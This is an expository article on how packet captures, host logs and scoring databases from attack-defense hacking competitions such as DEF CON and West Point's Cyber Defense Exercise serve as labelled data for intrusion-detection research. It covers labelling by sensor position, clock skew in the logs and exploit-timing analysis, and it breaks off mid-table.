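# Packet captures and logs from cyber attack-defense competitions as research data

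## What cyber competitions record and release

In an attack-defense competition, teams defend live computer services while other people attack them. Universities, armed forces and hacker conferences run these contests for training and sport. The best known, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, dates to 1996. Security researchers seldom get recordings of skilled people breaking into computers while others try to stop them, but these contests produce them. Some organizers publish the event's network traffic, the defended machines' logs or the scoring database.

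### Two forms of contest

*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) sorts cyber competitions by competitors' roles. At the DEF CON finals, every team attacks and defends at the same time. Each team runs the same deliberately flawed programs on its own machine, and its players look for the flaws, fix them in their own copies and exploit them in other teams' copies. Twelve teams reached the 2025 finals, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account.

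In the other form of competition, students only defend. The main American example is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC). Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), up to eight students form a blue team, the defenders, and face a red team of professional penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission. A blue team that attacks anything outside its own network faces immediate disqualification. MACCDC's *2025 Mid Atlantic Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) directs the red team to map each network, break in, take certain files and leave others behind. A white team of organizers judges, and volunteers play the customers and employees whose work must go on. Military exercises such as West Point's Cyber Defense Exercise and NATO's Locked Shields follow the same plan.

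The difference matters in practice to researchers because an organizers' red team is a small group using machines that the organizers can list in advance, whereas every team at DEF CON both attacks and is attacked.

In contests where teams attack each other, organizers divide play into rounds, or ticks, usually of a few minutes. In each round their software plants a new flag, a secret string, in every team's copy of every service. A rival who breaks in can read the flag and submit it for points. The same software checks that the service still works, so that teams can't protect themselves by switching it off. *Playing a CTF*, a guide for entrants to the ENOWARS contest, explains that the gameserver stores the flag through the service's ordinary functions, as a customer would, and later retrieves it with a token that rivals do not have. DEF CON has at times not awarded uptime points. Under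 the 2018 rules, Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, the organizers ran all the service machines themselves and installed a team's patch to a program only if it passed a functional test. Defense-only contests check uptime too. The scanner described in the *Competition Scoring Guide* from ISEAGE, at Iowa State University, tries each service every five minutes. NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* gives half the points for service checks and half for business tasks, then subtracts up to half of the possible total for successful red-team activity.

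### One break-in, six records

An invented break-in shows what each kind of record is good for. In a contest with five-minute rounds, every team runs a small web service for storing notes. At 11:02 a player on Team 4 scans Team 9's server, checking thousands of ports for open ones, and finds the notes service. The player then reads the program's code for half an hour and discovers that a malformed file name makes the service run any command hidden in it. At 11:40 the player sends such a request. The reply contains the current flag, which Team 4 hands in a minute later. A script repeats the theft every round until Team 9 installs a patch at 12:25, by which time Team 4 has nine flags.

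A packet capture (pcap) holds every network packet that a sensor recorded, with its contents and timestamp. In the capture from this contest, an analyst would see the scan as a burst of connection attempts, the full text of the malformed request, and the flag in the reply. Players read captures the same way during the game. The SRLabs account describes a tool that marks any conversation in which a flag left the team's server. It also describes how the team, which lacked the audio expertise that one exploit required, captured a rival's working attack and replayed it.

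The half hour of reading, however, produced no packets. Such gaps can last all night at DEF CON. Georgia Tech reports that teams at the August 2026 finals could keep working after the day's official hours. Encryption limits what a capture reveals. If the notes service had used it, the capture would still contain the messages' sizes, times and addresses, but the file name and flag would be unreadable. Addresses can be misleading. The ENOWARS router rewrites them so that uptime checks and attacks seem to come from the same machine, which keeps teams from simply blocking their rivals. A victim's own capture can also lack some attacks. Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2021 Finals* (2021) explains that attackers in that year's DEF CON finals could use a "stealth" port, whose traffic the organizers withheld from the victim, but earned only half the points for flags captured that way.

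A network flow record summarizes an exchange between two machines in one line. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, gives the usual definition of a flow as packets that share a source and destination address, a source and destination port, and a protocol. The record also includes times and traffic volumes. A scan still stands out in this form because it produces thousands of tiny flows within seconds. A theft is harder to recognize because it may appear only as something like 900 bytes in and 1,400 bytes out, which could also be a user saving a note. Encryption removes nothing from flow records, since they never include packet contents, and 60% of the surveyed datasets provide them.

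An intrusion detection system (IDS) reads traffic or logs and raises an alert when something matches a known attack or departs from normal behavior. It would very probably flag the scan. But the notes service exists only in this contest, so nobody has written a pattern for its flaw, and the theft may well pass without an alert. An IDS can also flag harmless traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá consider a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. With one attack for every hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

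Host logs come from the computers themselves. Team 9's server might have logged the odd file name after decrypting it, the command that the service ran and, at 12:25, the changed program file and the restart. Host logs are the richest source on the defender's side, and the only one of the six likely to record the patch itself rather than just a sudden run of failed attacks. However, they contain only what an administrator chose to log, and an intruder with enough control can erase them. They also don't cover the player's own laptop.

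Game-state data, the organizers' scoring database, reduce the attack to nine entries, each recording that Team 4 took Team 9's flag from the notes service in a particular round. These entries are clearer proof that the break-in worked than any other record. After the 2021 finals, Order of the Overflow released the game state and a database of all game events and help requests alongside the captures. The entries don't show how a team obtained a flag. Team 4's first flag looks the same whether its player found the flaw or replayed another team's attack. Flags that a team stole but never submitted are not recorded. Defense-only contests have a rough equivalent in the judges' sheets and in the incident reports that students write to win back points. NCCDC asks that these reports include addresses, a timeline, the access obtained and the damage done.

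The last of the six records is the red-team log, the attackers' own account, kept as notes or as a recording of the commands they typed. It comes closest to showing what they intended, because an attacker could note that the 11:40 request was a serious attempt to read the flag and that an earlier, similar one was a typing error. Red-team logs are still awkward to use. *DEFENGRAPH* (2026) draws on a five-day live exercise with six professional attackers and eight defenders, for which the organizers kept the attackers' terminal commands, the alerts, the defenders' chat and their incident tickets. Commands and alerts did not correspond directly, and a single ticket could cover several alerts, so experts had to validate which attack belonged with which alert and ticket.

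### Ground truth

Those experts were producing ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which recorded events were attacks. Researchers use it to label data, and without labels nobody can count what a detector caught and what it missed. Ground truth is scarce throughout the field. As Goldschmidt and Chudá point out, even experts may struggle to verify whether a connection was hostile, and traffic that is normal on one network is an anomaly on another. Labelling traffic by time and by the addresses of attacker and victim is a common shortcut, but it is prone to error because an infected machine also goes on sending innocent traffic.

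Competition organizers know who is playing and on which side, so the traffic can be labeled by team. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015) used DEF CON captures, which the organizers had stored separately for each of 20 teams, to build about 10 million attack records, each labeled with the sending and receiving teams. A company could establish far less about strangers on its network. However, the team labels do not show whether a packet belonged to a scan, a failed guess or a theft.

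*Datasets are not Enough* (2021), a survey of labelling methods, reports that capture-the-flag data are unlabelled by default and that researchers have used network security tools to label them. But an IDS with no pattern for the flaw in the notes service would label the theft harmless, and a detector trained on those labels would learn the same mistake.

Changing a dataset's labels can substantially change how detectors score. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) held a detector's alarms fixed and changed only the labels, which changed its precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks. *SoK* (2026), an audit of traffic labels, cites work in which repairing the construction and labelling of CIC-IDS2017, a popular test dataset, changed the ranking of detectors. Labels may also cover only one kind of record. The sample entry in *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative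 Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) is a simulated company network of 450 machines with labelled flows but unlabelled host logs, so researchers studying what the attacker did on the machines would have to label those logs themselves.

### Why researchers turn to contests

Company networks are an obvious place to study intruders, but their traffic is full of confidential material. Owners who share it may have to remove addresses and message contents, which also removes the exploit. Only 17% of the datasets covered by Goldschmidt and Chudá have purely real normal traffic. Real attacks appear in 19% of the datasets, and in under 14% of those since 2020.

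Most public attack data come from test networks, as they have since the DARPA datasets of 1998 and 1999. Researchers script the ordinary user activity and launch the attacks, usually with standard tools. They can label the data fairly easily because they scheduled the attacks. Such data usually lack a human defender who might notice a scan, patch a service or force the attacker to change approach. Competitions have people on both sides, and the machines hold no customer data. Entrants also know the terms of participation. NCCDC, for example, warns them that network activity "may be logged and subject to release".

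Competition data are still a small part of what is publicly available. The survey, which runs to 2023, lists the captures from West Point's 2009 exercise, which contain 24.4 million packets from four eight-hour periods. They are labeled only indirectly, as users must work out the labels from accompanying logs. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute the modest interest in this dataset and a few others of its age to limits in their labels or features. Another entry, UWF-ZeekData22, comes from a wargaming course at the University of West Florida. Its 18.56 million flows are labeled directly, using participants' own logs, but 99.9999% of the malicious traffic is reconnaissance and discovery. As the notes example suggests, this may be because a scan produces thousands of flows and a theft produces one.

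DEF CON, Locked Shields and the Czech exercise Cyber Czech have no entry among the 89. The Mid-Atlantic CCDC captures appear only as an unlisted source that some researchers had used. People in the field nevertheless know where to find the recordings. Suricata's *Public Datasets (PCAPs)*, a page in the manual of a widely used IDS, recommends the Mid-Atlantic files for testing. In the catalogue of dataset surveys kept by FKIE-CAD, a German research group, the West Point data appear in five earlier surveys and the DEF CON archive in six, though always as a collection of files rather than as a dataset. Using the recordings as evidence requires labelling, which the contest organizers mostly did not do.

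Researchers who did that work have used the records in three main ways. Some measure attacker timing, such as the time to first exploit, which runs from a service's release to a team's first successful attack on it. Others study defender response, meaning what a blue team does under attack and how soon. A third group uses the records to train and test intrusion detection systems. More recently, AI agents have created a possible fourth use, which is comparing them with people. SRLabs reports that at the 2025 DEF CON finals, an autonomous agent solved three of the challenges in the five matches that won its team a side tournament of one-on-one games. That comparison requires a human baseline, a measured distribution of human performance or behavior under stated conditions. It is an open question whether recordings made for sport and training can provide one.

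## Labelling traffic by sensor position at West Point's Cyber Defense Exercise

Most competition recordings reach researchers without labels. In 2009 a group at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to solve this by placing sensors so that their position would identify the traffic. Everything captured by a sensor next to the attackers' machines would count as attack traffic, and nobody would have to inspect the packets. The traffic came from the Cyber Defense Exercise (CDX), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) held every year from 2001 to 2017 for students of the American and Canadian military academies. West Point published recordings from 2009, 2016 and 2017. The last two rely on the NSA's own list of successful break-ins rather than sensor position.

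### The data West Point wanted to replace

By 2009 the standard test data for intrusion detection were ten years old. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had produced them in 1998 and 1999 with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory by simulating the traffic of a medium-sized US Air Force base. In the simulation, 33 inside hosts, some real and some simulated, exchanged traffic with 12 outside hosts. Sangster, O'Connor and colleagues, in *Toward Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets*, call the DARPA data highly innovative for their time. They also list the known faults: low traffic rates, no validation, outdated attacks, and none of the stray and malformed packets common on the real Internet. Many researchers had stopped publishing results based on these data alone.

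The worst fault in the DARPA data was an accident of the simulation. Every internet packet carries a time to live (TTL), a number that the sending computer usually sets to 64, 128 or 255. Each router subtracts one, so that a lost packet cannot circulate forever. The value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers crossed, not on the sender's intentions. However, all the malicious packets in the data had a TTL of 126 or 253, which would fit machines two routers away that started from 128 and 255. Two critics, Mahoney and Chan, built a trivial detector from this alone. A more elaborate detector trained on the same data could score very well by learning the same pattern, and would then be useless on any other network.

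Sangster and colleagues expected live players to leave fewer such traces than scripts do. Competitions also take place every year, so each new recording would contain current attacks. They did not claim that their recording was as valuable as the DARPA data had been when new. The TTL check is still needed when training a detector on the CDX recording, because the CDX attackers also shared one connection to the exercise network.

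### Three sensors in April 2009

A single sensor in the middle of a network records attacks, ordinary use and the defenders' maintenance work mixed together. Sangster and colleagues proposed putting sensors as close as possible to each source, so that each sensor would record mainly red (attacker), white (simulated user) or blue (defender) traffic. The labels are coarse, like the team labels on the DEF CON captures. The method also requires attackers and defenders to use different machines, so it would not work well at DEF CON.

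Labelling traffic by sensor position was particularly useful at the CDX because the red team could draw on more than 65,000 addresses, which made addresses an unreliable basis for labels.

The exercise ran from 21 to 24 April 2009. In a talk that August, Sangster and OConnor listed nine teams from eight institutions. Each team built and defended a network that had to provide a web application, chat, email, a directory of machine names (DNS) and Windows user accounts. Each team also had to connect three workstations that the organizers supplied and the students had reason to distrust. About 30 people from the NSA attacked these networks for eight hours a day. About 20 organizers used the services by hand, as customers or staff would, while scripts on the workstations browsed web pages. The exercise ran entirely over private links with no connection to the Internet.

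West Point placed three sensors. Sensor A was on the line connecting the red team to the exercise and could capture the attacks on all nine teams. Sensor B was at the edge of West Point's network, before the team's filters, and sensor C was at the main switch inside.

The three positions were meant to be used together. A packet recorded at both A and B would be traffic from the red team to West Point. If an incoming packet appeared at B but not at C, the team's filters had stopped it. Sensor C also recorded exactly the traffic that reached the team's IDS, so a researcher could have run another detector on the same input and compared the alerts.

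West Point supplemented the captures with logs from its servers and network devices, alerts from its IDS, and the emails in which the team captain reported suspected attacks to the judges.

### What the sensors missed

To hide what they were doing, the red team ran a program that generated harmless email and web traffic. Sensor A, on the attackers' line, recorded this traffic along with the attacks, so a label of "red" means only that a packet came from the attackers' side. Sangster and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a detector might treat the attacks and their cover traffic as a single event to be recognized. Their main remedy, however, is a detailed red-team log, and they recommend that the attackers' own computers record every tool and command in future exercises.

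A second fault came to light four months later. The United States Military Academy's *Misconfiguration Issue of NSA Span Port* (2009), a notice on a blog for users of the data, reported that sensor A had probably captured traffic in only one direction. It copied traffic from a monitoring port on NSA equipment, and that port had apparently passed on what the red team sent but not the replies. This matters less for West Point, since sensor B recorded both directions. For the other eight teams, the data contains requests without replies, and an analyst would usually see from the reply that an attack had worked.

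Sensor C's recording was never released. A reply under the same notice attributes this to "integrity issues with that machine". Without the recording, researchers cannot compare the traffic on the two sides of West Point's filters, so an attack that the filters blocked looks much like one that reached its target and failed there.

The attackers scanned West Point's network almost constantly, flooded it with connection requests for 15 minutes and probed the email, web and DNS servers by hand, but West Point's team suffered no major compromise. The recording contains traffic from machines infected with rootkits, hidden control programs that the NSA had written for the exercise. Otherwise it contains mostly attempted attacks, so it offers researchers little evidence of what skilled intruders do once they are inside a network.

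### Logs from the future

The *CDX CTF 2009* entry in the catalogue of FKIE-CAD, a German group, reports that the original files are no longer at their old address and that a search of the academy's site did not find them. The entry preserves a few sample lines from the logs, dated 9 to 11 November 2011, two and a half years after the exercise.

The clocks on West Point's exercise machines were almost certainly wrong. Sangster and OConnor's talk of August 2009 already included an IDS alert dated 8 November, so the November dates can't come from a later event. A shift of 931 days moves 21–24 April 2009 to 8–11 November 2011, and because it is exactly 133 weeks, the days of the week stay the same. According to the catalogue, the web server's log covers only the last day of the exercise, and its sample lines are dated 11 November, which corresponds to 24 April under this shift. The reason the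 clocks were ahead is unknown.

The shift matters in practice because the logs were supposed to supply the labels that the sensors could not. For example, the alert in the talk records an attempt at 13:05 on 8 November to reach files outside the public part of a web server at 154.241.88.201. According to Homoliak and Hanacek (2019), in *ASNM Datasets*, that was the internal address of West Point's web server, which appears in the border capture as 10.1.60.187. So the packets to look for are those sent to 10.1.60.187 at about 13:05 on 21 April.

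The 931-day figure is approximate because the machines' clocks were not all in sync. One sample line from the log collector contains two timestamps for the same message, 51 seconds apart. The web log also uses winter time, five hours behind UTC, although the eastern United States is four hours behind in April. An analyst who converts everything to UTC before subtracting the 931 days may therefore be an hour off.

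Addresses cause similar trouble. The United States Military Academy (2009) warned users that its published network diagram was a planning document that might omit last-minute changes, and that some addresses were translated twice as traffic crossed the network.

### Forty-four attacks

Homoliak and Hanacek, of Brno University of Technology, worked through these obstacles to turn the 2009 recording into a small labeled dataset, ASNM-CDX-2009. They wanted to detect buffer overflows, attacks that send a program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites memory and can make the program run the attacker's code. West Point's IDS, the widely used Snort, had logged 65 of these attacks.

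They found that the log and the border capture were roughly 930 days apart. After translating the addresses, they looked for each of the 65 in the packets and matched 44, of which 37 were against the web server and seven against the email server. All 44 were in two capture files, both begun on the first morning. The researchers took another 5,727 connections from the surrounding traffic and labeled them legitimate. Each connection has one label that marks it as attack or legitimate and a second that adds the service.

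Homoliak and Hanacek found no association between the Snort log and the capture from the NSA's side, so they used only the border capture. Although West Point's experiment was meant to label traffic by sensor position, these labels come entirely from IDS alerts and omit attacks that the IDS missed. Any of the 21 unmatched overflows in the same stretch of traffic may also be labelled legitimate.

For each connection, the researchers computed features that do not depend on the packets' contents, such as the sizes and timing of packets in each direction and how the connection closed. They tested three standard classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth in rotation. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Naive Bayes did best, catching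 37 of the 44 attacks with one false alarm (F1 90.24%). A support vector machine caught 34 with one false alarm (86.07%), and a decision tree caught 33 with six (79.52%).

These results are respectable but rest on very few attacks. A single attack changes the detection rate by over two percentage points, and the gap between the first two classifiers is only three connections. Naive Bayes also had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen the features by testing them on that classifier. Overall accuracy was above 99.7% for all three, but this is nearly meaningless because a program that called every connection legitimate would reach 99.2%. Since West Point suffered no major compromise, the classifiers probably learned to recognize failed attacks. A successful overflow may look different, because the attacker goes on to use the machine.

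### The 2016 and 2017 releases

West Point's later recordings are much larger and contain successful attacks. Petullo, Klimkowski and colleagues offer both years' data free of copyright on the release page, *CDX*, and will mail it on a hard drive to anyone who finds the download too slow.

| | 2009 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sensors with published data | Attackers' line; West Point's border | Outside the core firewall; internal subnets; user workstations | One, inside West Point's network |
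| Compressed size of captures | About 12 GB, logs included | 130 GB | 37 GB |
| Logs | IDS and DNS logs for all four days; web and aggregate logs for the last day | 15,455,997 records | 959 MB compressed |
| Evidence of attacks | IDS alerts; team captain's emails | NSA's list of compromises | NSA's list of compromises |
| Disk images | None | Four workstations, before and after | Four workstations, before and after |

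In 2016 the three sensors together covered the team's network. One recorded traffic between the core firewall and the outside world, another copied traffic from the main switch, which served every internal subnet except the users', and the third recorded the users' workstations. The sensors ran from 4 to 24 April, although the scored exercise lasted only from the 11th to the 14th. Sangster and colleagues had pointed out that some detectors must first learn what normal traffic looks like, and that a four-day contest has no quiet period for this. The extra week at the start may help. The 2017 capture has gaps in time, but it holds everything that crossed the team's subnet while the sensor was running.

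The logs come from the monitoring system the students built, and include logins, Windows events, web and email server logs and, in 2016, network flows. According to *The Use of Cyber-Defense Exercises in Undergraduate Computing Education* (Petullo, Moses and colleagues, 2016), the system collected some 300 million messages while the students built and defended the network. The published file for 2016 therefore holds about one in twenty of them. The releases also include the students' blacklists of suspicious domains and addresses, which record how the defenders responded and help identify traffic they thought hostile. In 2016 the students recognized the red team's main tool as Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for controlling machines after a break-in, and one of them wrote a script that watched for its signatures and blocked the domains it used.

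None of these sensors was near the attackers. Evidence about who did what comes from the NSA's time-stamped list of compromises, which is a form of game-state data. West Point won in 2016, but Petullo and colleagues write that the red team compromised the tokens "within every functioning academy network with ease". West Point scored 77% for protecting its information, below the average of 81.63%. Its largest advantage was in keeping services running, where it scored 85.96% against an average of 52.60%. At least one team had a perfect score for protection, which by Petullo and colleagues' account means that its network was not functioning.

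In 2016 Petullo and colleagues said they were labelling the data, but the release page offers no labelled version. There will be no further recordings of the same kind, because the NSA (2018) replaced the exercise with one in which the academies compete against each other, without the NSA's red team.

### From a listed compromise to packets and logs

Anyone who wants labels must therefore make them from the list. NSA's *CDX 2017 Exercise Directive* (2017) contains the rules needed to interpret it. On every scored server and workstation, a program called Token Agent kept a few small files, called tokens, that stood for secret information. Any user of the machine could read them, but only an administrator could change them. The defenders lost confidentiality if the red team submitted a token's contents, and integrity if the agent found that a token had changed. Losing integrity was more serious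 because it implied full control of the machine.

In a hypothetical example, the 2017 list contains three entries for West Point's file-transfer (FTP) server on 12 April, at 14:20, 14:35 and 15:10, each for a token that the red team handed in. The analyst first has to deal with repeats, since Petullo and colleagues warn that much of the 2016 list consists of duplicate reports. The NSA's scoring counted repeated breaches of the same kind on the same service as one within each six-hour period, so the three entries would count as a single compromise at 14:20. This rule suits scoring but is rather crude for research, because the entry at 15:10 might be a second theft by another route. It is safer to start from the earliest entry and keep the others for checking.

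The entry records when the red team submitted the token, which was after the theft. Token Agent replaced the tokens regularly, and a stolen token counted only while it was current, so the theft must have happened after the last replacement. If the agent had last replaced this token at 13:40, the theft happened between then and the submission at 14:20. If the time of the last replacement can't be recovered, the analyst knows only that the theft happened before 14:20. An integrity entry should be closer to the time of the event, because the agent checked its files constantly, but the event may not have been an attack. The scoring system also recorded a breach when a student deleted a token by mistake.

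The exercise ran on Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind UTC, which packet captures normally use. If the list follows exercise time, the window in the capture is 17:40 to 18:20 UTC. The analyst should confirm this with an event that appears in both packets and logs, such as a request to the web server, and for 2017 must also check that the sensor was running. The team's network diagram gives the server's address, which will be in West Point's range, 10.1.60.0 to 10.1.60.255. For the 2016 data, the analyst must also choose a sensor, and the one on the main switch would be the place to look for a server.

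The analyst now has 40 minutes of conversations with one server, most of them harmless. The analyst cannot pick out the attacks by address alone, because the red team and the simulated users both worked from the exercise's imitation Internet, where all addresses began with 10.2. Cover traffic caused the same problem in 2009. However, one large group of sessions is easy to identify, because the program that tested whether services were up logged in as "rubberneck" and FTP normally sends user names unencrypted. The analyst can set these sessions aside with some confidence, since the rules barred the red team from attacking the accounts that the program used.

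The remaining traffic might include a login at 13:58 from an unfamiliar address, followed by the download of a file from the token directory. The server's log should show the same login and perhaps the name of the file. The analyst can then search earlier packets, firewall records and other servers' logs for the address, to find when it first appeared and whether it was used to scan the network or guess passwords. This search may well miss some of the attacker's earlier activity, since an attacker with thousands of addresses need not use the same one twice.

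The resulting labels will vary in certainty. If a token is readable in the reply, the label is certain. If the only candidate is an encrypted connection at a plausible time, the label can be "probable" at most, and some entries will match nothing. For the four user workstations, comparing the before-and-after disk images may reveal programs that the attackers left behind. There are no such images for the servers.

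Better evidence may once have existed. The NSA directive required the red team to document the time and manner of each access to a token, and to deliver the details within ten days of the exercise. This record would be close to the red-team log that Sangster and colleagues had asked for in 2009, but it is not among the released files.

### What the times can be used for

Even a perfect match between the list and the packets would not reliably show how fast the attackers broke in, because the workstations often came to the students with rootkits already installed. These represented the effects of careless users and unknown flaws, and the students had to find and remove what they could. An attacker who stole a token from a workstation in the first hour may only have activated a rootkit planted weeks before. Theft times from the servers, which the students built from trusted software, are a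 better measure of break-in speed.

Under the 2017 rules, attackers who tried a technique on one team had to try it in good faith on all the others, so a delay before an attack on West Point may reflect work on another academy's network. The red team's membership also changed, which makes attacker skill hard to hold constant across the releases. The 2009 team came from the NSA and the Defense Department, whereas CyberScoop's *Inside the NSA's CDX, a high-tech competition pitting cadets against elite attackers* (2017) describes a group that also included people from US Cyber Command and foreign militaries.

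The timetable is the main difficulty in studying defender response. Students had to leave their systems alone from 22:00 to 09:00, while the red team could continue, so the rules prevented any reaction to a break-in at 23:00 for ten hours. Scoring also distorted decisions during the day. Petullo and colleagues report that on at least one occasion the students left a compromised machine on the network because they would have lost availability points by taking it down. In the logs, this could easily look like a failure to notice the intruder.

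### Marking packets at the source

West Point also used the exercise to test its own defensive software, and two of the systems affect how the recordings should be read. Two students and a faculty adviser developed the first, SimpleFlow, which ran on the Linux workstations in 2016. It was meant to stop stolen files from leaving the network and to find out what the thief was trying to do. *Studying Naive Users and the Insider Threat with SimpleFlow* explains that most access controls hide the intention behind a forbidden act by blocking it immediately. SimpleFlow lets the act continue until the information is about to leave the network.

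The system tracks information as it passes from program to program. An administrator marks certain files as confidential. When a program reads one, the operating system's kernel marks that program as tainted, and then does the same to any program that receives data from it. Every packet a tainted program sends carries a mark in its header called the "evil bit", a name taken from a 2003 April Fools' proposal. A network filter blocks packets with this mark and replies in place of the attacker's server, so the malicious program sends its message as if it had reached the server. The filter records the message and discards it.

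The evil bit is in effect a label that the defended machine attaches automatically, and it is far more specific than a label based on a sensor's position. But it means only that a program had read a confidential file, which an honest user's program might also do. According to *SimpleFlow*, the project's page, administrators can exempt trusted programs, and at the CDX the token software was exempt. An attacker with full control of the machine might bypass the system, and Petullo and colleagues concede that some slow and unreliable ways of smuggling data out remained.

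A sensor between the workstation and the filter would record what looks like a complete conversation with the attackers' server, even though that server never received a packet. A researcher using the 2016 captures could mistake such conversations for successful thefts, or mistake the response times of West Point's own software for those of the attackers.

SimpleFlow required changes to the kernel, which ruled out Windows. Its successor, VisorFlow, monitors the operating system from outside, through the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. It therefore works with both Windows and Linux, with some loss of speed, according to the project page *VisorFlow*. West Point used it in the 2017 exercise to contain careless users and malicious insiders, according to *Using VisorFlow to Control Information Flow Without Modifying the Operating System Kernel* (2017).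 Its logs are part of that year's release. If a token was stolen from a machine that VisorFlow monitored, the logs may identify the program that read the token's file, which an analyst could not learn from the packets or the NSA's list.

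## Attack and patch times in the DEF CON finals

The NSA's list of compromises shows when its red team handed in each stolen token. The scoring database of a DEF CON final shows the same for every flag that any team stole from another, and the organizers have published it along with the traffic. *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* (Yam, 2016), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, matched the database to the traffic for the 2014 finals to learn what made teams win. It also reports how soon each team first broke into each service and how soon it patched its own vulnerabilities. A comparison with AI attackers would need these figures, but several of them measure something other than their names suggest.

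### The game in 2014

Twenty teams played 272 rounds of five minutes over three days in August. Each team defended a small ARM computer running four programs that the organizers had written with flaws in them. The programs were eliza, a text-based game about a space economy; wdub, a web server; justify, a constraint solver; and imap, a mail server. A fifth service, badger, was a radio chat program on an electronic badge. Its traffic went over the air, so the captures don't include it.

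Each team's copy of a service started with 417 points. When rivals stole its flag, the owner lost 19 points for that round, however many thieves there were, and the thieves shared the 19 equally, rounded down. A team whose service was down also lost 19. (The database calls the secret strings "tokens" and the points "flags", a trap for anyone new to the data.)

These rules gave teams a reason to attack first and to keep their exploits to themselves. A team that was the only one to steal from a victim earned 19 points, whereas ten teams stealing from the same victim earned one point each. A service that rivals stole from in every round ran out of points in the 22nd, after less than two hours, unless its owner had won some back on the same service. Once it ran out, further thefts took no points from its owner.

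### Finding stolen flags in the traffic

The captures total 285 GB in 6,120 files. Nearly all the traffic was hostile, and an intrusion detection system has no patterns for programs written for a single contest, so Yam worked backwards from the flags to find the attacks.

A flag was a string of 26 random letters and digits. The database stores only every other character of each flag, presumably so that someone who broke into it could not use the flags. It also stores a hash, a fingerprint computed from the whole string. To find the flag stored as zKizlsYvZjxSX, Yam searched for any string with those characters in the odd positions, then computed its hash to confirm the match. Because the database gives the round in which a team handed in each flag, Yam had to search only the capture files from around that time. Yam also ran a second search for flags in Base64, a common way of rewriting data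 as plain characters.

A flag leaving a server also reveals the attack. Yam looked at what the attacker had sent over the same connection just before the flag left, which usually included the exploit. This method fails when the compromised server opens a new connection back to the attacker, or when a backdoor from an earlier break-in sends the flag. For example, the South Korean team Raon_ASRT left a one-line script on rivals' machines that sent the team eliza's flag every 60 seconds.

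The database contains 17,689 thefts, counting each flag once for every team that stole it. Yam found the flag in the traffic for 89% of them. The Taiwanese team HITCON, which finished second, stole 748 of the 1,894 missing flags, and Reckless Abandon, which finished fourth, stole another 619. Both teams probably disguised the flags as they sent them out, though some packets are absent from the captures, perhaps because the recording system could not keep up. The traffic is therefore least informative about HITCON, which was the first team to break into three of the four networked services.

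### Comparing exploits

Yam compared each team's first successful exploit for each service to see whether teams copied each other. Comparing two exploits byte by byte does not work because one extra line break shifts everything after it. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, also gave too much weight to harmless additions.

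The thesis therefore uses dynamic time warping, an algorithm for comparing series that run at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same spoken word. It treats an exploit as a series of numbers, one per byte, and lines up two series in order while letting one element match several neighbors in the other. Each match costs the difference between the two values, and the algorithm finds the alignment with the lowest total cost. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i bytes of exploit a with the first j bytes of exploit b, then

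D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

The series 5, 9, 2 and 5, 9, 9, 2 are at distance zero because the 9 in the first can match both 9s in the second. The series 5, 9, 3, 2 is at distance one from 5, 9, 2 because the extra 3 has to match the 2.

Longer exploits produce larger distances, so Yam divided each distance by the median size of the exploits for that service. When plotted, the results for all pairs of teams formed clusters with gaps between them. Yam used the first gap as the limit below which two exploits counted as the same. For eliza, the limit was 0.02.

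The method treats byte values as quantities, so 144 and 145 count as nearly identical even though they can be unrelated instructions in machine code. It failed completely on imap, where the text of the exploit changed with every use, so Yam manually sorted those exploits by the order of their mail commands. The four services had 11 groups of exploits, or variants, in total.

### Attack rates and automation

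For each team, Yam also counted the attacks that returned a flag the team then handed in, and divided the total by the number of rounds in which the team handed in at least one flag. The rates ranged from 30 attacks per round for Gallopsled to 540 for BalalaikaCr3w. With 19 rivals running four services each, 76 attacks would have been enough to hit every service once. The American team PPP, which won, made 310 per round. HITCON made 65, but the true figure was probably higher because of its hidden flags.

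Launching 310 exploits in five minutes requires automation. Traffic from PPP, HITCON and the Chinese team blue-lotus in rounds 91 and 92 comes in bursts at regular intervals, as a script on a timer would produce. Yam suggests that teams may not have known when a round began and kept firing to avoid missing one. The practice seems to have continued. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2015), the organizers from 2013 to 2017, published a sample query with the next year's database. Its results include a counter, apparently of duplicate submissions, that was 18,441 for PPP and zero for nine of its 14 rivals.

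Automation makes the dataset look much larger than it is. Yam's counts add up to 505,869 successful attacks, which yielded at most 17,689 flags. Those flags came from 68 occasions on which a team broke into one of the four networked services for the first time, using 11 variants. A researcher who treated each attack as a separate observation of human behavior would mostly be measuring the delay set in a script.

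### Time to first exploit

Yam dated each team's first exploit of a service to the round in which the team first submitted a flag from that service. This assumes that teams attacked as soon as they could, so a team that held back a working exploit would appear slower than it was.

The main statistical difficulty is how to count teams that had not broken into a service by the end of the event. Their attack times are censored, since they might have broken in later or never. Yam assigned 273 rounds in these cases, one more than the event had, and averaged each team's times over all five services. HITCON had the best average, 122.8 rounds, even though it never scored on badger, which almost no other team did either. Its average over the other four services was 85.25 rounds.

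The table below, calculated from the thesis's figures, shows how the treatment of failures changes the picture for each service.

| Service | First team to succeed | Teams that succeeded | Mean round, failures counted as 273 | Survival-curve median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eliza | HITCON, round 32 | 19 of 20 | 83 | 63 |
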